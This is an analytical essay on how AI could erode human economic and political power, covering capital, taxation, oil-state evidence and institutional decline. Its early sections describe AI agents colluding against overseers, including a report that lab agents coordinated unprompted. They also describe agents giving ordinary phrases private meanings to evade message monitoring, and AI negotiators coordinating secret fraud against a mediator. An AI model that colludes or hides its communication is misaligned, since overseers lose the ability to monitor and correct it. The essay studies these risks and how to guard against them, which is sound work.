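People who leave the design to later AI may ask several systems to check the answer, but those systems may all miss the same flaw. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls this *monoculture collapse*, a failure in which AI agents built on the same model, or on similar ones, all make the same mistake. The failure looks like success because every agent agrees and none reports a problem.

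Suppose each of three AI reviewers misses 5 per cent of unsafe contracts. All three will miss about one unsafe contract in 8,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in 20 if they are copies with identical weaknesses.

Real models make partly correlated errors. Gradient Institute describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and using different providers or architectures didn't remove it. The 60 per cent figure doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, so a hospital or an army can't use it alone to work out how much safety a second model adds.

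Shared errors would be especially dangerous in negotiations. Two hostile governments might take advice from systems trained on similar data, and both systems might underestimate the same risk of escalation. Each government could then consult a third system and get the same answer. An AI system used to judge another's work may also give higher ratings to reasoning that resembles its own.

Gradient Institute recommends combining AI checks with human review and fixed rules, using models with meaningfully different training, and treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar question as a possible warning sign. However, a mixed group of agents may be less consistent or efficient. Cooperation could also be harder if systems that think alike can more easily predict and trust one another.

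### Cooperation that leaves people out

AI systems can also cooperate at other people's expense. Suppose a delivery costs each of the ten freight firms 90, and competition keeps the price at 92. If every firm's pricing system commits to charging 110 for as long as the others do, profit per delivery rises from 2 to 20, and customers pay the extra 18. The firms have formed a cartel using the same kind of conditional promise that stopped the race between the two AI companies.

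Whether developers would notice that they had trained their systems to do this depends on how they measure cooperation. They could compare the total welfare people actually got with the total they could have had. The cartel scores very well if the total includes only the firms' owners. If it also includes customers, the owners' gains are at best a transfer from customers, and there is a net loss once some people stop buying deliveries they would have bought at a price of 92.

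Critch warns that the research he recommends could produce machines that cooperate better and faster than people, and that these machines could gradually exclude people and perhaps replace them entirely. In the Production Web, the automated companies trade with one another very successfully. More cooperation among them would strengthen the web unless their agreements also protected people outside it.

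Agents can also work together against the people who are supposed to control them. According to Gradient Institute, AI agents in training and testing at leading laboratories have recently found one another and started working together without being explicitly told to, although each was meant to work alone. An overseer who relies on one AI system to report another's misconduct needs to keep the two from colluding.

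Reading AI agents' messages may not be enough to monitor them. Dafoe and colleagues review earlier experiments in which agents developed their own signals over a limited channel and used them to cooperate, including in negotiations. These signals typically lacked the structure of human language. Agents built on language models can write in plain English, which is easier to monitor, but they could still give ordinary phrases a private meaning.

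Kosoy noted in a comment on Critch's article that if AI systems are not well aligned with their users, it may be better for them to be bad at coordinating. This is a reason to put alignment research before work on AI cooperation, at least for the most capable systems. A cautious developer could still work on cooperation between companies and governments, or on ways to verify promises, while preventing agents that might be misaligned from making private agreements.

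### AI as a go-between

AI systems might also help people bargain with one another. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI could act as a trustworthy mediator and help design *incentive-compatible* rules, under which each party does best by telling the truth.

Suppose a regulator wants to pay one of three companies to postpone a risky training run. The delay would cost them 30, 40 and 60, but only the companies know these figures, and each would like to exaggerate. A mediator announces that it will choose the company with the lowest stated cost and pay it the second-lowest figure. If all three are honest, the first company gets 40 for a delay that costs it 30. It gains nothing by claiming 35, since it would still get 40, and if it claimed 45 it would lose the deal.

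This works as long as the companies act separately. If the second company agrees to claim 60 instead of 40, the first gets 60, and the two can share the extra 20. AI negotiators that are good at keeping promises to each other would make this fraud easier to organise. A mediator therefore works best with parties that can keep a public agreement but can't easily make a secret one. That combination is difficult to arrange with the same software.

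Both sides would also have to trust the mediator. Whoever controls it could favour one party or learn everyone's secrets. If all the parties' advisers share the mediator's blind spots, the advisers won't notice when it makes a bad proposal. Cryptography could limit what the mediator learns, and a human court could hear appeals, although this takes time.

A mediator can only weigh the interests of those who take part. Faster bargaining among automated firms would do little for their former employees unless somebody represented them and the firms had a reason to make concessions. A law could give workers and customers a place in the negotiations. Without such a law, the firms would bargain with them only if they needed something from them.

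## Can people keep economic power once their labour is not needed?

Firms now need ordinary people's work and money, which gives people both the explicit and the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Much of this control works through wages and sales. For example, arms makers have to pay engineers more if engineers dislike working for them, and tobacco factories close if households stop buying cigarettes.

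Automation could weaken people's control over the economy both as workers and as consumers, because an employer that people avoid could use AI instead, and households that lose their wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues describe two pressures to automate besides competition. Firms pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers but have few such costs for AI. And when people expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it, so skilled workers become scarce and firms have even more reason to automate.

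A government could replace lost wages with a grant, but the grant wouldn't give people the leverage that comes from being able to withhold needed work. Take three people who each receive $40,000 a year, one as a nurse, one from a state grant, and one from dividends. They can all buy the same things, but only the nurse has much human leverage, because only her refusal would hurt whoever pays her. If she stops working, her hospital has to cancel operations. If the second person refuses the grant, the state saves $40,000. If the third sells her shares in protest, someone else buys them and the company carries on.

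An income gives people some leverage over shops, which compete for their money wherever it comes from, but none over whoever provides the income. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace labour would give society less incentive to care about people, and would make those already in power more effective and harder to remove. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes the same blogger's best case, a "much richer Norway" with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives very well but hardly anyone can affect the wider world.

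### When would labour stop mattering?

Wages may survive a great deal of automation. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to compare policies:

output = F(machines, G(human thinking, AI))

Machines include computers and robots, and a person or an AI system has to operate each one. The function G describes how human thinking and AI combine, and the result depends on whether AI can do every essential task or only some.

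Suppose a hospital treatment costs 100, of which 90 pays for tasks that machines can take over and 10 pays for nursing that only people can do. If automation makes the first part 99 per cent cheaper, the treatment costs 10.9 and the nurses receive 92 per cent of it. Similarly, in the model, labour's share of income eventually recovers as long as people remain essential for some tasks, though this may take a long time and many people may have to change occupation.

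If AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income falls towards zero. The physical equipment that AI runs on becomes the scarce input, and its owners' share approaches 100 per cent. The four kinds of policy below are mainly meant for this second case.

Ownership is already much more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42 and wealth 0.75. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts ownership of publicly traded shares above 0.9. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in cheap homes, which are of little use to an automated economy.

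| Measure | Who pays | Who can revoke it | If another country declines | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required human roles | Firms and their customers | Legislators, though firms can also empty the role of content | Its firms can work faster and more cheaply | Leverage, if the person can really refuse |
| Cash transfers | Whoever pays the taxes that fund them | Legislators, in any budget | Investors may move capital there to avoid the taxes | Income |
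| Broad ownership | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | Legislators, by changing property law | Companies may move there | Income, and some leverage if owners can vote or withhold something |
| Taxes on AI or capital | Owners or consumers, depending on the tax | Legislators | Investment moves there | Public revenue |

### Jobs that the law requires

A law could require companies to keep people in certain roles. Suppose a water company must have a human engineer approve every change to its treatment process. If the software can't act without her approval, she and her colleagues have leverage because they can stop the company from operating. If the law only requires the company to employ an engineer while the software runs the plant, she still has an income, funded by water customers, but going on strike would not disrupt the plant.

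Even the better version gives leverage to very few people. A thousand engineers might hold it, and ten million customers would have to hope the engineers used it on their behalf.

Public-finance economists see little point in preserving work for its own sake. According to research cited in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), once labour has lost its economic value, governments should make payments conditional on work only if work benefits people in ways they don't take into account themselves. This conclusion is based on well-being and leaves out workers' power to refuse, which could make a job worth keeping even if a machine would do it better.

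Governments could also try to keep people's labour valuable. A tax on robots, for example, gives firms a reason to develop tools that help workers rather than replace them. Korinek and Lockwood think steering technology this way can help early on, but report that it stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless as a permanent solution.

Laws that require people to hold certain roles are harder to maintain in industries that face foreign competition. Hospitals and waterworks have to operate where their customers are, so a national law can cover every competitor. But factories compete with imports, and if a neighbouring country lets software run its factories alone, the country with the law must tax or block those imports, subsidise its own firms, or lose the industry.

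### Cash transfers

A *universal basic income* is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues find that people in trials generally work only slightly less and have better well-being and security, but no country has adopted one permanently. The trials provide little evidence about leverage, because participants could still get jobs.

A grant also has to keep up with the economy. Suppose it starts at $20,000 when average income is $100,000. If average income grows by 20 per cent a year and the grant stays the same, after twenty years the grant will have fallen from 20 per cent of average income to about half a per cent. If AI-run firms are bidding for land and energy by then, $20,000 may not pay the rent. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying the grant to income from capital, but they expect owners to lobby for slower increases. A government could therefore make the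 grant worthless without abolishing it, simply by failing to raise it.

Recipients of a grant could object by voting or protesting, but not by withholding anything the payer needs, so the grant is only as secure as their political power.

### What is left to tax?

Most rich countries raise a large part of their revenue from wages, which shrink as labour's share of income falls. A formula in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), taken from Korinek and Lockwood's work, gives the most a government can raise from labour as a fraction of output:

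maximum = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, tax revenue can reach 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, but less than 10 per cent of output when the labour share is 10 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, people do little of the work but still consume most of what the economy produces. They recommend taxing consumption, because a constant tax on spending doesn't discourage saving. A tax on robots or computers would discourage investment, so they keep it in reserve. A "token tax", which charges for the small units of text that AI systems process, fits this stage if only final consumers pay it.

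In the second stage, AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they earn, so a tax on human consumption does not reach those earnings. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI's capital to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent.

An example shows why the rate is so low. Suppose the AI's capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, after whatever it spends on its own aims. A 4 per cent tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow, while a 10 per cent tax takes 12 and leaves 108. The higher tax brings in more each year for fifteen years, and after that the lower one does. The 4 per cent figure depends on the model, though, and under a different standard assumption about how people value consumption over time, the best rate in this example is about 11 per cent.

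The harvesting model describes how much people should take from an AI system that owns everything, but it assumes that the system will pay its taxes. Somebody would still have to be able to collect them. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge this limit and set aside the case where AI stops respecting human property, because redistribution would then be irrelevant. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, but the company had no input into the analysis, according to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*.

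Economists disagree about taxing capital earlier. Suppose an owner earns $100 million a year and spends $1 million. A 50 per cent consumption tax collects half a million from her that year, and the other $99 million buys more robots. The tax will apply to that money if she or her heirs ever spend it, but in the meantime they control a growing part of the economy. They could also put off spending until a friendlier government cuts the rate. Trammell and Patel point out that capital ownership can become completely concentrated even under a flat consumption tax that never changes and whose revenue is shared equally. They want a steep tax on capital itself, although it would slow growth, because they care about who holds power as well as who can afford what. Their criterion seems better for preventing disempowerment.

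Growiec and colleagues also favour taxing capital, and they rate token taxes as the least effective option in the long run. In their model, AI software becomes abundant and earns a shrinking share of income, while computers and robots earn nearly all of it. A token tax could still raise useful money for some years.

Capital can leave, however. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She can't move a factory, but she can put all her new investment in the other country. At a 5 per cent return, Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the other after around a decade. If automation raised returns to 100 per cent, this would take a year at most. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters. The country that attracted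 them might outgrow all the others combined, and economic sanctions wouldn't deter it.

Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but rent from land and other natural resources makes up at most about 5 per cent of income, which limits what the tax can raise. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Growiec and colleagues discuss, countries agree to cap their production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build within the cap, and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. Evasion is harder because companies have to pay before they build, but the plan needs the same kind of international agreement as a capital tax.

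### A share for everyone

*Universal basic capital* gives everyone a stake in productive companies instead of a payment from the government budget. One proposal would make large firms transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to the population. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another, in which AI companies would pay a tax in equity, giving the public part ownership of them. Existing shareholders bear the cost of both proposals because their holdings shrink.

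Owning shares has two advantages over receiving a grant. Dividends rise with profits, so people don't have to campaign for an increase every year. And a government that wants to take the shares back has to confiscate property, which is more conspicuous than failing to raise a grant. Korinek and Lockwood add that shares work as insurance, because they pay little if AI falls short of expectations and people still have wages, but a lot if AI replaces workers.

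Companies could try to avoid the transfer by moving abroad. The supershares proposal would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a foreign company would owe as much as a domestic one with the same sales. This would protect countries with big consumer markets better than those with small ones, and would stop working if companies no longer needed consumers.

Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. This protects people's income, but it also stops them from selling in protest, which is one of the few ways an owner can refuse to go along with a company. They could still vote, if the shares carry votes. But if 300 million people jointly own 20 per cent of every company, each person's stake is about one part in 1.5 billion, so only the combined vote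 matters and the leverage belongs to whoever casts it. Fund managers who answer to the members could use that vote to force companies to keep people in important decisions, whereas a fund controlled by a minister would mainly give the minister leverage.

A government could give people computing power instead. Suppose each citizen had the right to a small part of a country's data centres, and companies had to rent it from them. One person's refusal to rent would have little effect, but ten million people refusing together could shut down an industry, much as a union can. This comes closer to the nurse's position than any of the financial schemes do. Citizens would keep this leverage only while companies couldn't get enough computing power elsewhere and the data centres' operators obeyed the citizens' refusals.

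### Would owners keep control?

Even people who own a lot of capital may not keep their power. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats became minor players or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years, even though they had owned most of the capital and controlled politics. The new factories and railways needed enormous investment, which should have made the aristocrats stronger than ever.

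Millidge gives five reasons to expect the same for people who own capital when AI takes over production:

- The valuable kind of capital changes, as it did from farmland to factories.
- Investors can't buy a slice of everything, because much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders can't invest in.
- Owners can't charge each borrower or tenant the most he would pay, because they don't understand the new businesses well enough. The surplus goes to AI agents, which can save it.
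- Small leaks add up when the economy grows quickly.
- Managers know more than shareholders and run the company from day to day, so owners may lose control long before they lose ownership.

The fourth reason is that existing owners' losses compound with each round of growth. If they keep 99 per cent of the value in each round, their share of the economy halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they probably keep less than 50 per cent today. At 50 per cent, they would have less than 1 per cent of the economy after seven rounds. The disempowerment would be relative, since Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now while their power declines. He thinks their political power will outlast their economic power.

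In the best reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a commenter on its LessWrong copy argued that owners should keep most of the capital if aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI and nobody uses violence. The commenter imagined aristocrats who held some percentage of capital in 1800, with the same percentage of industrialists and workers wholly devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would not have needed to know about railways, because their loyal industrialists would have built the railways for them.

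Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* gives a reason to expect that people will keep economic power. Machines, unlike people, can be owned and controlled by their producers. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy worked for themselves, but an AI system that outcompetes an old firm will usually have a human owner. The wealth that one person loses then goes to another person, and the human share stays the same.

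This is a good answer to Millidge's argument about humanity as a whole, provided that alignment works and costs little. But it doesn't show that people without capital would keep any power. If all the leaks went to the owners of three AI companies, humanity would still own 100 per cent of the economy, but almost everyone would be as powerless as if machines owned it. The reply is therefore a reason to spread ownership early, before wealth is so concentrated that its owners can prevent this.

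One commenter pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that we notice the families that survived and forget the ones that revolution and land reform destroyed. Even the surviving families only weakly support the case for ownership, because they kept an income but lost the power to govern.

Millidge proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people. He would let AI agents do short tasks and require systems that people can control or audit. He believes companies have little reason to build fully independent agents anyway. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a long-term goal is worth more than one who can't, and that the same should be true of AI.

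### Industries that need living customers

Andrew Critch, who wrote the Production Web story, tried a different way to keep people economically important. He started a healthcare company when many people in his field were working on AI control. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he explains that he still spends a day or a day and a half a week on the control problem, but thought others were neglecting what happens to industry after people learn to make AI obey.

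Critch divides industry into two parts. The *machine economy* consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The *human economy* consists of the industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education, entertainment and care of the environment. He fears that the machine economy will grow while the human economy shrinks, until machines can sustain an economy with no people in it. He considers this more likely to kill everyone than an early loss of control.

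Obedient AI wouldn't prevent this if some of the people giving the orders didn't mind. Critch uses *successionism* for the attitude of people who foresee that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes and accept it. Some hate humanity, some see AI as its children, some have fallen in love with an AI system, and some care more about a short-term goal. They can work together without sharing a motive or even revealing one.

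He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to go along with the replacement, and to gain power by doing so until they die too. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to believe that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel this way. These conversations are not a survey, but a small group could matter a great deal if it ran the fastest-growing companies.

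Not everyone who sympathises with AI is a successionist. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, for example, describes a future in which people and AI systems share power peacefully, which someone could support without accepting anyone's extinction.

Critch lists three ways to resist: social movements that celebrate humanity, laws that require human involvement in industry, and businesses that strengthen the human economy. He chose the third because he thinks it is neglected and can support the other two. A hospital chain, for example, needs patients to make money, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He describes his aim as regulatory capture by humanity, "as a special interest group relative to machines". He also thinks products persuade people better than reports do, and cites ChatGPT, which he believes did far more than all the earlier papers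 to make policymakers notice AI.

He picked healthcare from among the human industries partly because it helps people now, whatever happens later. It also forces developers to work out how AI can look after someone while respecting their choices and consent. Progress in healthcare also shouldn't alarm rival states much. He thinks Americans would worry less if China's hospitals became much better than America's than if China made the same advance in education or entertainment, which can spread propaganda.

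Critch's company collects a patient's medical records, researches a question about their health, and helps them prepare for a doctor's appointment. This is useful, but far from steering the world economy. The strategy needs many such companies, and he asks others to found them. He also helps run a fund that gives grants to businesses without taking shares.

In a comment on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader asked how people could maintain this regulatory capture without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they must not lose that power in the first place. He wants to preserve the final say that people still have over healthcare as its customers, and he suspects industry will do more to achieve this than legislators or algorithm designers.

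The answer works only if the effort starts early. Patients have influence while they, their insurers or their governments can pay. If wages disappear, a healthcare company's real customer is whoever funds the treatment. The company would have good reason to lobby for cash transfers, making it a valuable ally, but it could profit from people who were alive and insured even if they had no control. If AI also replaced doctors and nurses, patients would lose the staff who could strike on their behalf.

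Another commenter raised the harder objection that machines can multiply much faster than anything specific to people, so the human economy will soon be too small to matter. Suppose human industries start at 20 per cent of the economy and grow by 5 per cent a year, while machine industries grow by 20 per cent. After twenty years, human industries make up less than 2 per cent. The commenter concluded that people will survive only if they can direct a large part of what the machines do.

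Critch anticipates part of this in his post. He wants human industries to gain enough from AI over about five years to increase humanity's collective abilities and let people "keep pace with machines". Better medicine and education could make people more capable, but each industry's growth also depends on its customers. Steel plants can keep growing by selling to machines that build more steel plants, whereas the number of patients limits how much hospitals can grow. It is hard to see how industries that serve a nearly fixed number of people could keep pace for long unless something also limited the machine economy.

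A small industry can still have political influence, as farmers do in many rich countries, though they rely on sympathetic voters and officials. A third commenter was somewhat hopeful because most economic and political power now belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. If so, Critch's successionists could win only if everyone else failed to notice the danger or agree on a response, and AI might help them do both. But by the time they agreed, the majority might no longer have enough power for their opposition to matter.

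## Can political power survive when the state no longer needs its citizens?

Cash transfers, public shareholdings and laws that protect human jobs all rely on a government that keeps its promises. Citizens can enforce those promises partly because the government needs their taxes, and needs some of them to guard its buildings and process its paperwork. If AI did this work and generated the revenue, the government could break its promises without losing much.

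The worry assumes that, historically, the state's dependence on its citizens helped them win rights and made those rights hard to take away. If AI ends that dependence, the rights will rest on law, habit and the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues trace many rights to the needs of states. States had reason to build schools if they wanted skilled workers, and to give ordinary people a say in politics if they wanted a motivated army. Even some autocracies invested in education and the rule of law because they needed a productive population. Kulveit and colleagues think this investment helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

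*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an example from ancient warfare. Bronze made good weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later let states arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the elite, power spread, and economic inequality fell. A state that kept to chariots would have lost its wars, so this change did not require rulers to become kinder.

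Being needed does not by itself make people free. Slave-owners needed the people they enslaved, and the dictatorships of the twentieth century needed conscripts and factory workers. People gain power from being needed only if they can refuse to cooperate as a group and survive the consequences. It is therefore safer to say that the state's dependence on its citizens made rights possible and hard to take away than to say that it produced them.

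People who stop being needed don't lose their rights at once, either. Pensioners do little paid work and few of them could fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. But a government that cancelled an election in those pensioners' countries would still need millions of working people to go along with it. Nobody has seen how much power votes give people when the government doesn't need that cooperation.

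Governments will have good reasons to automate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if someone controls them successfully, don't take bribes, build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction. Citizens might get less corruption and better services. However, a system that never defies orders will also carry out unlawful ones, and it won't tell journalists about them.

### The intelligence curse

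Drago and Laine call the problem the *intelligence curse*. They argue that governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in people once their revenue comes from AI. The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others. Ross, in *Politics of the Resource Curse*, traces that term to a 1993 work by Auty. A *rentier state* lives mainly on income from such resources rather than on taxing its citizens' work.

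A government that taxes wages gets back part of what it spends on schools, because educated children earn more later. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always want human teachers, a common reply to fears about automation, but ask why a government that gains nothing from educated workers would fund the schools.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their customers grew to shares like these, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. The figure would be easy to collect. But it could only show that a government needed its citizens less, not how it was treating them, since Norway and Saudi Arabia have very different politics.

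### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Oil states are the best available test of the argument because their governments can raise a lot of money with little help from the public. The political scientist Michael Ross is the best-known defender of the view that oil money keeps dictators in power. A ruler who has it can keep taxes low and spend heavily on supporters.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the evidence that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another over a few decades, and oil countries may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, scoring its level of democracy from 0 to 100. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to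 become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a statistical model of 163 countries that allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found a resource curse that began around 1980. They argue that data from most of the two centuries could not have revealed one. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms. One estimate puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974.

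Their other objection is that Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries had no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries made much larger gains, so oil may still have held democracy back.

Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the countries without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, non-producers democratized five times as often.

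The size of the effect is less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point over five years if they date the start of the curse to 1980, but by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. Even on favourable assumptions, oil explains only about 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy within authoritarian oil states after 1984. They tried many starting years, and the curse disappears if they choose one before 1976. They believe nationalisation caused the change but say they can't prove it.

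Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, because a comparison with countries that had no oil is essential and the timing fits their explanation. They found that oil did no measurable harm to democracy while foreign companies took the profits. If AI companies keep most of what they earn, governments won't become rentier states of the familiar kind. They may instead depend on a handful of companies, which would give those companies the leverage that taxpayers used to have.

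### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil seems to protect dictatorships more than it destroys democracies. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil income made autocracies less likely to become democratic but on average had no effect on existing democracies. Similarly, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not.

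Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived oil wealth. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and working courts. Its national oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing*, names Botswana alongside Norway as a resource-rich economy that has done well, though economic success is not the same as democracy.

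This is good news for any established democracy that grows rich from AI. But Norway still raises about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and people staff its ministries, police and army. It shows that a democracy can survive when the state needs its citizens somewhat less, but there has been no oil state that hardly needed them at all.

Living conditions vary widely among resource-rich autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

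Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. In their view, Omanis did well partly because they could frighten their government. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, and they note that a ruler who has bought off the public can later return to repression. Oman also shows that a state can treat people generously without giving them power.

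### How AI income differs from oil income

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its pipelines, and it has a reason to educate its population because the oil will run out or lose its value. AI doesn't run out, and it could replace the guards and the clerks as well as the taxpayers.

Other differences make AI less dangerous than oil. Most oil states own their oil or control the company that extracts it, whereas AI belongs mainly to private companies with many shareholders. Oil wealth has often reached poor countries with weak institutions, but the country with the most advanced AI companies is one of the oldest democracies. Its courts, newspapers and opposition parties could act before much work had been automated.

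The evidence from oil therefore suggests only that people without political rights find it harder to win them when their government has a large independent income. Whether people who already have rights would lose them is an open question, and may depend on whether AI replaces the police and civil service as well as the tax base.

### Can short-term decisions add up to disempowerment?

A democracy might also lose the ability to govern itself without anyone trying to take it away. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower, larger risks.

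In Sahoo's account, AI systems that choose what people see favour whatever holds their attention. When a flood is in the news, the response gets money, while the office that plans flood defences loses staff to the emergency. After several crises, the planners have left and the government relies on AI to do their work. As officials stop making these decisions themselves, they get worse at questioning the AI's decisions, so they delegate more. The systems also keep pursuing the values people first gave them, and fewer people can notice when those values are out of date.

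The main equation describes human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend:

capacity next year = capacity now × (1 − δ × delegation − α)

Delegation is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, from 0 to 1. It rises as capacity falls and as vivid news crowds out everything else. α applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year. It loses half its capacity in under four years and 95 per cent in about sixteen.

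Sahoo reports that capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years with these values, 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss, and 8 to 12 years with faster ones. He takes the same outcome in all three versions as evidence that the conclusion is robust. But the decline is built into the model, because the equation has no term for hiring, training or reform. Capacity can only fall or stay level, so continued delegation will eventually bring it close to zero, whatever the rates.

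Adding a recovery term changes the outcome. If training restores 5 per cent of the missing capacity each year, capacity settles at about 23 per cent of its original level, even with a 17 per cent annual loss. If training restores 17 per cent, capacity settles at half. Either level is enough only if it is above the point of no return. Sahoo argues that institutions past that point won't rebuild, because doing so would compete for money with AI that already works better. That political claim may be true, but the equation doesn't test it.

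The rates are also weakly supported. Sahoo draws them from research on outsourcing, privatisation and lost skills. For α, he cites skill losses of 5 to 15 per cent a month and converts them to 8 to 12 per cent a year, but even 5 per cent a month compounds to 46 per cent a year. One work he cites for the fading of unused skills, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, concerns short-term memory and, judging by its title, argues against decay.

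For historical evidence, Sahoo sorts parts of the US federal budget into prevention and emergency spending. Adjusted for inflation, prevention spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and it didn't recover when the economy did. He gives these amounts as 86 and 52 per cent of all federal spending, but that would make the total only about $175 billion, so the percentages must refer to a small part of the budget. The figures fit the idea that emergencies crowd out prevention, but they can't show that AI makes the problem worse or that the problem becomes irreversible.

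Given the model's assumptions, the point of no return comes after about 18 years without any remedies. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, combined with budget rules that favour important problems over conspicuous ones, delay it to about 25 years. Separate, protected funding for long-term work delays it to about 38. Sahoo reports that a full package of reforms leads to recovery, but the printed equation can't produce a recovery, so that result needs some further assumption.

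The paper's most useful idea, which doesn't depend on its numbers, is that a right to challenge a decision is worth little if nobody has the skill to use it, and people lose that skill while the right formally remains. Sahoo adds that an appeals procedure could even speed up delegation to AI if it reassured the public while other AI systems reviewed the appeals and rejected nearly all of them.

### Constitutions and elections

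A constitution restrains a government because other people obey the constitution. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, a court can order him out, but the order works only if officials stop taking his instructions and, if necessary, police officers remove him. If machines do the work of those officials and officers, whether he leaves depends on whose instructions the machines follow.

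Constitutional protections could still work if control of the machines passed automatically to whoever held legal authority. For example, the right to command an automated police force could expire on the day a term of office ends unless an independent electoral commission renewed it. The ruling party would then need the commission's cooperation to stay in power. This safeguard would fail if the ruling party chose the commission, or if its own engineers could override the expiry.

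Voting is most valuable early, while carrying out the result still requires persuading people. This is partly why Drago and Laine want to prolong the period in which people and AI work together. They fear that the intelligence curse would be much worse if the public noticed automation and then went through it within a single election cycle. If automation took twenty years, voters would have several elections in which to change course.

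### Police and soldiers who can refuse

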